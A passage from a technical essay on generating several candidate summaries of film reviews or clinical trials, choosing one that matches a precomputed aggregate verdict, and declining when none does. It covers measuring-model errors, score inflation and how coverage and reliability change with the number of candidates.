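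Such disagreement is common. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for it in Rotten Tomatoes reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics openly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the script or the acting.

Aghaebe and colleagues propose a different G, which they use to settle the content of a summary before a model writes it. They reduce each review to a set of opinions on seven aspects, such as "plot: negative" and "visuals: positive". They then look for the overall description ω that disagrees least with the reviews taken together, by minimising

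D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

where Kⱼ is the set of opinions in review j, d measures how far ω is from it, and f combines the distances. The result has one value per aspect, so it can report that a film looks wonderful and has a weak script, which a single average would hide.

How well this preserves disagreement about a single aspect depends on f. If f adds the distances, and each aspect must be either positive or negative, the best description takes the majority opinion on each aspect. A script that 60% of critics liked would then get the same label as one that all of them liked. Labels such as "positive" also ignore strength, so the middling film and the divisive one would still look the same on overall success.

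The same problem arises in medicine when a treatment helps in some settings and harms in others. Deeks and colleagues recommend reporting a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in similar studies. With M for the average effect, k for the number of studies and Tau for the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across studies, the 95% interval is

M ± t × √(Tau² + SE(M)²)

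where t comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose ten trials give an average effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and Tau is 0.30. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, so the average effect is significant. The prediction interval runs from about −0.42 to 1.02. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, about one in six is harmful. "The treatment works" would match a target of "significant effect", but a doctor should also know about the settings where it does harm.

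### Duplicated and unreliable sources

Averaging also relies on each source adding something new. If ten critics review a film and four like it, 40% of the reviews are positive. If four other newspapers reprint one of the favourable reviews and the system counts each copy, the fraction rises to 8 out of 14, or 57%, although no critic has changed their mind.

When a system pools trials, duplication also creates false certainty. Cochrane's rules for reviewers forbid counting the same participants twice because this "increases precision spuriously". If one trial from the five-trial example, with an effect of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.20, appeared in four papers, a system that pooled these as four trials would get a standard error of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.003, and an inconclusive trial would look conclusive. The match test cannot catch an error in the target, so a system has to group the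 reports of each trial before it calculates anything.

Unreliable sources are harder to deal with, because a source can be precise but unreliable. A large trial with a serious bias has a small standard error, so the standard formula gives it a heavy weight. McKenzie and Brennan's invented example shows how much excluding less reliable trials can change the result. They combine the p-values of 13 trials of midwife-led care and find strong evidence of a benefit in at least one of them (p < 0.001). When they keep only the three trials with a low risk of bias, they find no such evidence (p = 0.314).

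The second result does not show that the care has no benefit, since three trials have much less power than 13. McKenzie and Brennan give this warning, but their model text for reviewers says that the analysis of the three trials "suggested there was no effect". The cautious method has the same problem when its target is "effect" or "no effect", because treatments that don't work and treatments that nobody has tested properly fall into one category.

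### When there is no defensible target

A cautious summariser can run into trouble in two ways. In the first, the target is sound but no candidate matches it. The fault lies with the generator or the measuring model, and generating more candidates may help. In the second, the evidence is too thin or too varied to justify any value of z, so candidates have nothing to match and generating more can't help.

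DeYoung and colleagues' version declines only when no candidate matches the expected aggregate. A majority vote produces an aggregate even from a single tiny trial, and weak evidence will usually come out as "no effect". The system then looks for a candidate with that conclusion and releases it. The generator is unlikely to prevent this, since the models in MedEvidence seldom chose "uncertain effect" even when it was the right answer. To catch such cases, the system would have to check whether the expected aggregate makes sense before generating or testing any candidates.

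Human reviewers routinely make this check. Deeks and colleagues list "Do not do a meta-analysis" as one option when results vary widely, especially when they point in different directions, because an average may mislead. McKenzie and Brennan are more reluctant to rule out a meta-analysis. They accept a lack of studies, incomplete reporting and serious bias as good reasons not to pool, but say that reviewers who cite differences between studies should still consider it. Readers left to combine the results themselves may simply count the significant ones.

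The decision is therefore hard to automate. A program could refuse to set a target whenever a statistic for variation between studies exceeded some limit, but Deeks and colleagues advise against such simple thresholds because these statistics are very uncertain when there are few studies.

When reviewers decide against combining results, they still report them. Cochrane calls this "structured reporting of the effects". McKenzie and Brennan illustrate it with 12 of their invented trials, which they assume measured mothers' satisfaction in ways too different to combine. They put every result in a table, with the most trustworthy trials first, and describe the two most trustworthy in words. In one, 4 more women in every 100 were satisfied with midwife-led care, with a confidence interval from 4 fewer to 15 more. In the other, satisfaction was slightly lower. McKenzie and Brennan warn against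 adding that "the majority of studies" showed an improvement, because that would unintentionally bring back vote counting.

Reviewers who cannot pool trial results may still reach a conclusion, as Cochrane's did on inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. A system that required a pooled number to set a target would have declined to summarise those trials, although a careful reader could say something useful about them. In such cases, the target could be the direction of the effect, with a degree of certainty.

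In the extreme case, reviewers find no trials that meet their criteria. Cochrane publishes the resulting reports as "empty reviews", which show doctors and funders that a question is still open. McKenzie and Brennan note that a lack of studies may mean the field is young or the question is too narrow, and they suggest planning in advance to group similar treatments or patients more broadly. A summariser could also use broader groups, but it would then be answering a different question and would have to tell the reader.

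In the M3 dataset, Otmakhova and colleagues labelled each finding with a direction (positive, negative or no effect) and, separately, a level of certainty (strong, moderate, weak or no evidence). Targets of this kind distinguish strong evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. A system could then report in its summary that the question is open, and the match test could check for that statement.

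The same dataset shows that a target can be missing from the sources a system reads even when the evidence contains it. Otmakhova and colleagues began with 451 reviews and tried to trace their findings to sentences in the abstracts of the underlying trials. They kept 233, although they dropped some only because there were too many trials to match reliably. Some reviews had drawn on tables in the full papers. Others had compared two treatments that had each been tested only against a placebo. A system that reads only abstracts would find no target in such cases. It could fairly report that the abstracts do not settle the question, but not that the trials don't.

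## Generating candidates, choosing the closest, and declining

Once a system has a defensible target, the rest of the cautious method takes only a few steps:

1. Estimate the target z from the sources.
2. Generate N candidate summaries of those sources, c₁ to c_N.
3. Run the measuring model g on each candidate.
4. Discard every candidate that does not match. If z is a category, keep cᵢ only if g(cᵢ) = z. If z is a number, keep cᵢ only if |g(cᵢ) − z| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance.
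5. Return one of the survivors. For a category, this is the candidate to which the generator gave the highest probability. For a number, it is the candidate closest to z.
6. If there are no survivors, decline.

Step 5 needs two rules because all candidates that match a category match it equally well, so closeness alone can't choose between them. Suppose the target for a set of trials is "significant effect" and the generator writes five conclusions, ranked here by probability. The second and fourth report an effect, and the others report none. The system returns the second, the more probable of the two matches. If all five had reported no effect, it would have declined. A program can save some work by measuring the candidates in order of probability and stopping at the first match.

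DeYoung and colleagues followed these steps for the medical reviews, where their systems declined to answer for 9% to 45% of inputs. For films they left out steps 4 and 6, so the system always returned the closest candidate, however far it was from the target.

The method doesn't require retraining the generator. For a typical film, it classifies about 27 reviews to set the target, generates five summaries and measures each one.

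### Making the candidates differ

Five candidates are no better than one if they all express the same verdict. This is a risk with beam search, the usual way of generating text with older summarisers. Beam search builds several partial summaries at once. At each step it extends each one with every possible next token and keeps the B most probable results. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) points out that most of the finished texts tend to share a single highly probable beginning and so differ only slightly.

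Their alternative divides the beams into groups, which take turns at each step. The first group proceeds as usual. Each later group pays a penalty for choosing a token that earlier groups have just chosen at the same position. In the simplest version, which also did best in their tests, a later group ranks each possible token y by

log p(y) − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose y at this step)

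where λ sets the strength of the penalty. DeYoung and colleagues used five groups of one beam each, with λ = 0.5. Each earlier use of a token therefore multiplies its probability by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, when the next group ranks its options.

Suppose all five groups have produced "The film is funny" so far, and the generator gives "but" a probability of 0.50 as the next word, "and" 0.35 and "though" 0.15. The first group takes "but". For the second group, "but" now counts as 0.30, so it takes "and". For the third group, "but" still counts as 0.30 and "and" now counts as 0.21, so it takes "but". The fourth takes "and" and the fifth takes "but". Three summaries are now likely to continue with a complaint and two with more praise.

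Vijayakumar and colleagues found that λ values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while much higher values produced ungrammatical text. When people compared image captions from the two kinds of search, they preferred those from the diverse search for about half of the simplest images but for 83% of the most complex, which people tend to describe in many different ways. A film that divided its critics is probably more like the complex images.

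However, the penalty applies only to shared words, so five summaries can have very little vocabulary in common and still all report that a drug works. It also easily misses repeated words. If one group adds a word near the start, all its later words shift by one position and no longer line up with the same words in the other groups.

In *Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization*, Cibils, Musat and colleagues (2018) found that news summaries from diverse beam search copied less from the article than ordinary ones but were individually no better. They got better summaries by picking the best sentences from several of the diverse ones and merging them.

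Diverse beam search has to adjust the generator's probabilities at every step, which users of a hosted model such as GPT-4 can't do. For GPT-4, DeYoung and colleagues instead sampled five responses at a temperature of 0.6. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At 0.6, the probabilities in the example above would become 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The five samples are independent, so they could all give the same verdict.

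Sampling is now the easier choice for open models too. Before version 4.56, Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common toolkit for running language models, had *group beam search* built in. Hugging Face now offers it as a separate add-on.

### A worked example

DeYoung and colleagues print the five candidates that one system wrote for the comedy *You Don't Mess With the Zohan*. The target was 0.37.

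| Candidate, in paraphrase | Measured value | Distance from 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| A few laughs nearly make up for the uneven tone and stale jokes | 0.243 | 0.127 |
| It has some crude gags, but too few of them work | 0.429 | 0.059 |
| A few laughs nearly make up for the aimless, crass script | 0.288 | 0.082 |
| It has its moments, but the jokes are embarrassingly crass | 0.434 | 0.064 |
| The same as the previous one, followed by the words "The script" | 0.406 | 0.036 |

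DeYoung and colleagues' system chose the last candidate because it is the closest. Under the full procedure with a tolerance of 0.05, only that candidate would qualify, and the system would return it. With a tolerance of 0.02, no candidate would qualify, and the system would decline. Both tolerances were added here for illustration. DeYoung and colleagues only suggest in their conclusions that a system could decline to summarise a film when a summary is too far from its target.

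The winning candidate is a poor summary that breaks off two words into a new sentence. It is otherwise almost identical to the fourth candidate. Those two words are irrelevant to the film's quality, but they seem to have moved the measured value from 0.434 to 0.406, a larger change than the stricter tolerance allows. Without them, no candidate would have come within 0.05 of the target. If the tolerance is smaller than changes like this, whether the system declines will depend on chance.

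The match test did not reject the unfinished sentence because it only checks sentiment. A simple check that each candidate ends properly would have removed it. Another option would be to use the tolerance only to discard candidates and then return the most probable one remaining, as in the medical version. With a tolerance of 0.10, four of the five would remain, and the generator might assign the highest probability to one of the finished sentences. DeYoung and colleagues did not test this rule on films.

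All five candidates are also lukewarm to negative, and someone deciding whether to see the film would learn much the same from any of them. Declining under the 0.02 tolerance would withhold several usable summaries to avoid a difference few readers would notice.

### Results on film reviews

Choosing the closest candidate improved the agreement between summaries and critics for all 13 systems that DeYoung and colleagues tried. For five of these systems, the table gives R² between the measured sentiment of the summaries and the Tomatometer. The target was either the system's own estimate or the oracle.

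| Summariser | No choosing | Five ordinary beams, estimated target | Five diverse candidates, estimated target | Five diverse candidates, oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.723 |
| T5-Base | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.721 | 0.876 |
| Longformer | 0.551 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4 (sampled) | 0.808 | not tested | 0.814 | 0.914 |

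Choosing among ordinary beams raised PRIMERA's R² from 0.608 to 0.685, a little over half of the total gain. Making the candidates more diverse raised it further, to 0.749. Diversity helped PRIMERA more than a better target did. With ordinary beams, even the oracle target raised R² only to 0.731, presumably because the list often contained nothing close to the right sentiment. Diverse candidates barely helped Longformer, however, when the target was an estimate.

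GPT-4 gained almost nothing with the estimated target but a good deal with the oracle target. Its five samples therefore often included a better summary than its default one, but the estimated target was too inaccurate to identify it. This suggests that a stronger generator needs a more accurate target to benefit much from choosing among candidates, since an estimate good enough to correct a weak summariser may be no more accurate than a strong summariser's default summary.

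When the candidate closest to the estimated target was chosen, seven of the 13 systems scored above the human-written summaries (0.697). Only GPT-4 had done so without this selection. The comparison favours the systems, because the model that measured the candidates during selection also scored the results.

Choosing among diverse candidates slightly lowered scores on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. PRIMERA fell from 0.254 to 0.240 and GPT-4 from 0.166 to 0.159, and no system lost more than 0.022. The drop seems to come from the diverse search rather than the choosing, because PRIMERA's score stayed at 0.254 when the system chose among ordinary beams. The lower scores may reflect slightly less natural wording.

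DeYoung and colleagues also compared summaries using human judgements instead of the measuring model's scores. Two of them read 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries, each containing an ordinary summary and one the system had chosen from diverse candidates. Without knowing which was which, they judged which better matched the sentiment of the human-written reference. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They preferred the chosen summaries by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.003). If every pair produced a preference, a simple sign test would give roughly that p-value for a split of 65 to 35.

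The team drew the 100 pairs at random from the fifth of films whose two summaries differed most in measured sentiment. This is a sensible way to test whether large measured differences are real, since readers could hardly choose between two summaries with nearly the same sentiment. But the result applies only to the films where choosing made the most difference, and readers might well have seen no improvement for the other four-fifths. The comparison also tested only the choice between summaries, so it gives no evidence on whether declining would have helped.

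### Forcing a match while writing

Choosing afterwards is wasteful because the system writes five summaries and discards at least four. DeYoung and colleagues also tried steering the generator towards the target as it wrote, allowing a next token only if the measured value of the text so far stayed within ε of the target. They left out the results because the summaries were often disfluent.

One likely reason is that a balanced summary is seldom balanced halfway through. "The jokes are funny, but the plot is dull" might score 0.5 when complete but would score far higher after the first four words. With a target of 0.5 and a small tolerance, the rule would forbid that opening and push the generator towards words that are neutral at every point. The measuring model was also trained on complete phrases and sentences, so its scores for fragments may be unreliable.

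This approach also requires much more computation. If the system considered ten possible tokens for each of five beams over a 30-token summary, it would need 1,500 measurements, compared with five when it measures only finished candidates.

An advantage of steering is that any summary it completes matches the target, according to the measuring model. It still needs a way to decline, because the generator can run out of tokens that satisfy the rule. The system then has to widen the tolerance, go back and try different tokens, or return nothing.

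### Settling the aggregate before writing

A gentler approach is to work out the aggregate first and include it in the generator's instructions. Aghaebe and colleagues do this by merging critics' opinions on each aspect of a film before generation, so the language model does not have to choose between critics who disagree. The model turns each merged opinion into a short sentence, such as one saying that critics were split on the script, and then combines these sentences into a paragraph.

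They compared this with a method that gives the model all the reviews and asks it to combine them into one summary. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including how clearly each summary reported disagreement. Settling the aggregate first raised the score on that criterion from 1.18 to 6.42 for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B (6.68 and 6.63) and lowered GPT-5's score from 6.66 to 5.13.

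GPT-5 did improve at keeping positive and negative opinions the right way round, from 7.06 to 7.60. A strong model may lose useful detail when it works from a list of merged opinions instead of the reviews. So the main gain is making weak models reliable enough to use. Another language model gave these scores, although Aghaebe and colleagues saw similar patterns when they read summaries of 50 films themselves.

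Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, prompt the model to determine for itself how many of the reviews are positive and how many negative, and then to write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They tested this on sets of eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets, some evenly split and others split 75 to 25, and compared the mix of opinions in each summary with the mix in its sources.

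Counting first generally made the summaries fairer, particularly when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. It helped less with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the test. In one example, this model described the product without counting first, as the prompt had instructed, while the 70B version did count first. The fairest summaries came from prompts that contained the true counts. This fits the results for GPT-4 on films, where a better target also helped a great deal.

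*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) describes an even earlier intervention, choosing which reviews the model reads. If 70% of 1,000 reviews are positive, the system might select 50 reviews, 35 of them positive, while keeping the mix of topics and emotions close to the original. The model then has much less to read, and an unrepresentative selection is less likely to distort the summary. This can't correct a model that responds too weakly to the mix it is given, as most models did in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test.

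None of these three methods includes a way to decline, and only one version of Huang and colleagues' method checks the finished summary. In that version, one AI agent counts the opinions, another compares the summary with the counts, and a third revises the summary. The results were mixed, and the system returns the revised summary without measuring it again. All three methods can therefore fail without warning, since a model may miscount the reviews, or receive the right opinions but describe a mixed verdict as favourable. Adding a match test would be fairly easy, particularly for Aghaebe and colleagues' system, which already calculates a target. It could write several summaries from the merged opinions, measure each one and decline if none matched. Writing to the target should make a match more likely, so a system that wrote to the target and then tested for a match would probably decline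 less often than one that only chose among summaries written without guidance.

### Choosing sentences instead of whole summaries

A whole summary may match the target but contain a false statement, while a rejected one contains the sentence that the reader needed. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, avoid this by treating the candidates as a pool of sentences. Their system scores each sentence on its relevance and on how well the source supports it. It then looks for the set of sentences that maximises

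Σ uᵢzᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where zᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the summary and 0 if not, uᵢ combines its two scores, Rᵢⱼ is the similarity between sentences i and j, and α sets the penalty for repetition. The second sum runs over every pair of sentences. The user sets the maximum number of sentences. The version that Wang and colleagues favour replaces the penalty with a different measure of variety, but it uses the same scores. Finally, the system puts the chosen sentences in the order in which their content appears in the source.

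On sets of news articles, this raised PRIMERA's score on MiniCheck, an automatic test of whether the source supports each claim, from 63.1 to 85.4 out of 100. ROUGE-1 fell from 41.1 to 36.7. Some of the MiniCheck gain may arise because the system selects sentences using a similar kind of score. A blind human comparison of 100 pairs of summaries gives more independent evidence. Annotators preferred the selected sentences in 61 pairs and the model's direct summary in 26, with no clear preference in the rest. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) but marginally lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42), as one might expect when sentences come from different drafts. The comparison used summaries of single news articles, so it gives little evidence about sources that conflict.

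The system also checks each sentence separately, which does not ensure that the summary as a whole gives the right verdict. A summary that accurately described only the favourable trials would pass every check.

Sentence selection still needs a way to decline. Wang and colleagues' preferred version selects its full quota of sentences whenever enough are available, even if all of them are weak. It also can't recover a fact that every candidate summary left out.

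The two methods could be combined by requiring the chosen sentences, as a set, to match the target. Five candidates of three sentences each would give up to 455 three-sentence summaries to test instead of five, so a match would be much easier to find. Some of those combinations would read badly, and others might match only because the measuring model had scored them incorrectly. The system would still have to decline if no combination matched, for instance because every candidate reported that the drug worked when the pooled trials showed no effect.

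## Errors in the measuring model, and the effect of more candidates

The match test compares the target with the label or number the measuring model gives a candidate. If that measurement is wrong, the system may reject a good summary or release a bad one. Generating more candidates makes the release of a bad summary more likely, because each new candidate is another text that the model can measure incorrectly.

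### How accurate the two original models were

For films, DeYoung and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on fragments of film reviews that people had rated for sentiment. They kept these fragments separate from the summaries they wanted to measure, so that the model would not be biased towards human writing it had been trained on.

They then ran the model on the website's own summaries. Its scores correlated with the Tomatometer at r = 0.836, with a mean squared error of 0.022, so a typical miss was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of the five candidates for *You Don't Mess With the Zohan* spanned only 0.19, so errors of that size could easily change which one came closest to the target. Besides the model's misreadings, the error reflects staff writers who misjudged the critics and the difference between how many critics liked a film and how much they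 liked it.

For the medical reviews they used RobotReviewer as it was, without further training. On Cochrane's own conclusions it had an accuracy of 68.6% and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.577. The development set held 360 reviews, of which 113 had a significant pooled result. If the scores come from that set, only one set of counts fits them:

| Pooled result | Labelled "effect" | Labelled "no effect" |
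|---|---|---|
| Significant (113 reviews) | 32 | 81 |
| Not significant (247 reviews) | 32 | 215 |

RobotReviewer therefore recognised an effect in only 28% of the reviews that had found one, and half of its "effect" labels were wrong.

Let t be the chance that a match test accepts a candidate with the right verdict, and f the chance that it accepts one with the wrong verdict. The ratio t/f measures how strongly acceptance indicates that a verdict is right, and a ratio of 1 means that acceptance gives no indication either way. If RobotReviewer had the same error rates on candidates as on Cochrane's conclusions, then for a target of "effect" t would be 28% and f 13%, a ratio of 2.2. For a target of "no effect", t would be 87% and f 72%, a ratio of only 1.2.

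These estimates are probably too harsh, because they assume that every Cochrane conclusion plainly states the pooled result. Many are hedged, like the one on ibuprofen for children's migraine, and RobotReviewer may do better on blunt text. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scored well partly because its summaries opened with strong, direct statements of whether the treatment worked. If so, when the target is "effect", the match test will tend to select a candidate that says a drug works over one that says it probably works, even if the second is more accurate.

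Favourable wording can also cause the opposite error. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) discusses "spin", the practice of presenting a trial's results more favourably than they deserve. It cites a study in which spin in the abstracts of cancer trials made clinicians and researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial, although the main result was not significant. A measuring model could make the same mistake twice, labelling the trial "effect" when setting the target and then giving the same label to a candidate that copied the trial's wording. The labels would match, and the system would release the summary.

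### Language models as judges

A system built today would probably use a general language model to measure its candidates. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used one as a judge in *This Treatment Works, Right?* to test whether the wording of a patient's question changes a model's answer. They gave eight models the trial abstracts from Cochrane reviews and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the outcome in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

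When a model answered the same positive question twice, the judge gave both answers the same label only 76.2% of the time. Some of these pairs will really have disagreed. But even if every pair had agreed, a judge that was right 87% of the time on each answer would produce about this figure, since 0.87² is roughly 0.76. A judge that made the same mistake on both answers would still appear consistent.

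With one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. The team averaged over thousands of pairs, which made the judge accurate enough to show this small difference. A match test lacks this advantage because it relies on the judge's label for each individual summary.

A specialised medical model is not necessarily a better choice. Polzak and colleagues found that additional training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy on MedEvidence. They also found that models tended to do worse on longer inputs. This is mildly encouraging, because a measuring model reads one short summary instead of several trials.

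Using the generator to check its own work is riskier. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models write four solutions to each of a large set of mathematics problems. A checker then decided which solutions were sound, and a fixed rule chose the final answer. When each model checked its own solutions, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with a majority vote among the four answers. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked them with the same prompt and rule, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the vote.

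The ratio t/f explains the difference. It was 1.3 to 1.6 when models checked their own work, but 11.8 to 48.9 for the larger checker. A model that misunderstands something while writing is likely to misunderstand it again while checking. In one case, a model correctly quoted the condition that a girl is paid for mowing the lawn only after her first four times, then approved a solution that paid her for every time.

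Agrawal and colleagues cannot tell whether the larger checker did better because of its size, its different model family or its training in reasoning. Ratios as high as 48.9 may also be unachievable for summaries, which have no single answer to check. Still, RobotReviewer's estimated ratios of 1.2 and 2.2 are much closer to those of the models that checked themselves.

### Choosing and scoring with the same model

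Suppose every candidate for a film has a true sentiment of 0.50, the target is 0.40 and the tolerance is 0.05. No candidate should match. But if the measuring model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, each candidate has a 21% chance of matching anyway. The chance that at least one matches is 69% with five candidates and 99% with 20.

If the same model then scores the released summaries, they will all appear to agree closely with the target, although each is still 0.10 too favourable. The errors that made those summaries look good during selection also affect the scoring. Scores from a second model with unrelated errors would show no improvement.

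DeYoung and colleagues' film results have this weakness, and their blind comparison of summaries can't show how much of the improvement was real.

In the medical test the problem is more serious, because RobotReviewer did three jobs:

1. It labelled each trial, and the majority label became the target.
2. It labelled each candidate, and the system returned only a candidate whose label equalled the target.
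3. It labelled the returned summary, and the team compared this label with the result of the meta-analysis.

The text of a summary doesn't change between the second job and the third, so its label shouldn't either. Every returned summary must therefore have the same label as the majority vote, and the reported accuracy is the accuracy of the vote on the reviews that the system answered. Replacing every summary with any other text that got the same label would not change the score.

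This is an inference from the procedure DeYoung and colleagues published, not something they state. It fits well with their results, which include accuracy when the vote sets the target, but only the ROUGE score and how often the system declined when the target is an oracle. With an oracle target, every returned summary would carry the true label by construction, so accuracy would always be 100% and therefore uninformative.

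The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the vote's accuracy. AceSum answered 91.2% of the reviews, with a reported accuracy of 57.3%. The vote's accuracy across all reviews was therefore between about 52%, if it was wrong on every review that AceSum declined, and about 61%, if it was right on all of them. Always choosing "no effect" would have been right 68.6% of the time, so the vote was an inaccurate target as well as an unsound one in principle.

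Other systems had higher reported accuracies, up to 72.3%, probably because their candidates mostly reported no effect. Such a system finds a match mainly when the vote is also "no effect", and that vote is usually right in this dataset.

Machine translation researchers have studied this kind of inflation in more detail, because translation systems often generate many candidates and choose one with an automatic quality score. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 candidate translations of each text. When they used the language-model judge Prometheus 2 to choose among Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave the chosen translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06. But the score from COMET, a widely used metric trained for translation, fell from 81.58 to 80.78, and a measure of overlap with a reference translation fell from 49.80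 to 46.99.

Scoring with a different metric helps less than one might expect. Pombal and colleagues found that metrics similar to the one used for choosing also gave inflated scores, probably because similar training data and designs led them to make similar mistakes. Two different language models judging medical summaries could have the same problem.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 translations of each text and used a single metric to choose one. Automatic scores improved substantially, but human raters found the chosen translations no better than those the model produced by taking the most probable token at each step. People did prefer translations chosen with a combination of several metrics.

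*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one model only for choosing translations, scored the results with five other metrics, and added human ratings for English to Japanese. This is a reasonable precaution. The equivalent for clinical summaries would be to have people read a sample of the released summaries and compare each verdict with the meta-analysis, without seeing RobotReviewer's label.

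### More candidates for a single input

More candidates do not always help, even though they give the system more chances to find a good one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that shows why. The paper is about choosing answers to problems in mathematics, science and programming, but the formula applies to any system that generates candidates and accepts or rejects each one.

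Let p be the chance that a candidate has the right verdict. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Its total chance of acceptance is

s = tp + f(1 − p)

The system declines only if it rejects all N candidates, which has probability (1 − s)ᴺ. For inputs of this kind,

- coverage = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ
- reliability = tp / s

Generating more candidates (a larger N) increases coverage, meaning that the system is more likely to return a summary. It does not make a returned summary more likely to be right, because N does not appear in the formula for reliability.

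To see why, suppose the system checks the candidates in random order and returns the first one it accepts. However many rejections came before it, the probability that this candidate is right is tp/s, the share of accepted candidates that are right.

The result depends on two assumptions. For a given input, the candidates must be independent of one another, both in whether they are right and in whether the test accepts them. If the test accepts several, the system must choose among them at random.

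Reliability is easier to interpret as odds:

odds that a released summary is right = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

If the generator is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4:1 before any test. A test with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 multiplies them by 4, to 16:1, or 94% reliability. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the same test raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31% reliability. To improve these figures, a developer needs a better generator or a better test.

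Iyengar counts declining as a failure, so the paper's measure of success is coverage multiplied by reliability. This product rises or stays the same as N increases. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible should therefore keep generating candidates, though someone who mainly wants to avoid releasing wrong summaries may prefer to stop early.

### Easy and hard inputs together

Real inputs vary in difficulty, and then reliability does depend on N. Suppose half the inputs are easy (p = 0.8) and half are hard (p = 0.1), with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 for both. For 1,000 inputs, the formula gives:

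| Candidates per input | Easy inputs answered | Hard inputs answered | Coverage | Wrong summaries released | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 130 | 47% | 110 | 77% |
| 5 | 498 | 389 | 89% | 299 | 66% |
| 20 | 500 | 499 | nearly 100% | 375 | 62% |

As the system generates more candidates per input, its reliability stays at 94% on easy inputs and 31% on hard ones, but hard inputs make up a growing share of those it answers. Each candidate for an easy input has a 68% chance of acceptance, so the system answers most easy inputs on the first try and nearly all of them within five. The chance is only 26% for hard inputs, so many of them get their first accepted candidate late. With 20 candidates per input, the system answers almost every input, and its overall reliability falls close to the plain average of 94% and 31%.

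Increasing the number of candidates from one to five adds 417 summaries, a little over half of them right. Increasing it from five to 20 adds another 112, of which 110 are for hard inputs and about two-thirds are wrong. With 20 candidates, the system has almost lost its ability to decline.

Unless the test is perfect, so that f is zero, a long enough search will find a wrong summary that passes. If all five candidates for an input are wrong and f is 10%, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. With 32 wrong candidates, it is 97%.

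RobotReviewer's estimated error rates are higher. The cautious method most needs to decline when all five candidates contradict the target. At these rates, at least one of them would still pass about half the time if the target were "effect", and almost always if it were "no effect". The true error rates may well be lower for plainly worded candidates, because the estimates come from hedged human conclusions.

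### Similar candidates and a better choice among matches

Candidates for one input are seldom independent, since they come from the same model and the same sources. If all five were identical, the measuring model would accept all or none, and the system would behave as if it had only one. In the example above, coverage would stay at 47% and reliability at 77%. Partly similar candidates would give results between those for one candidate and those for five independent ones. Iyengar does not model this similarity and warns that ignoring it may bias the predictions, especially when N is large.

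The medical experiments show a similar pattern. DeYoung and colleagues tried 12 systems with both ordinary and diverse beam search, using five candidates each time. All 12 declined more often with ordinary beams, whose texts tend to be more alike. PRIMERA, for instance, declined 43.6% of the time with ordinary beams and 28.3% with diverse ones. Reported accuracy was higher with ordinary beams for 11 of the 12 systems, including PRIMERA (70.4% against 66.3%).

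This is what one would expect if diversity acts like a larger N, with the system answering more inputs but less reliably. However, these accuracies are those of the majority vote, so they show only that the vote was less often right on the additional reviews, not whether the additional summaries were worse.

The assumption of a random choice also fails, because the medical system returns the most probable match. If the generator gives higher probabilities to right verdicts than to wrong ones, choosing this way should make the system more reliable than the formula predicts. How much more depends on how well those probabilities separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

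For a numerical target, the system returns the candidate with the best score, so its accuracy depends on how often the top-scoring candidate is right. Iyengar shows that scoring can pick right answers more or less often than language-model judges do. On a set of mathematics questions, one scoring method picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for one call to a judge.

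### When the target is wrong

The formula so far assumes that the target is right. If there are only two verdicts and the target is wrong, t and f swap, so the test accepts a right candidate with probability f and a wrong one with probability t.

In the example, a single candidate for a hard input has a 26% chance of being accepted when the target is right. When the target is wrong, the chance rises to 74%, because nine in ten candidates are wrong and most of those now match the target. Only about 3% of the candidates accepted in this case are right. The system is therefore least likely to decline when the generator and the target are both wrong, which is when declining would be most useful.

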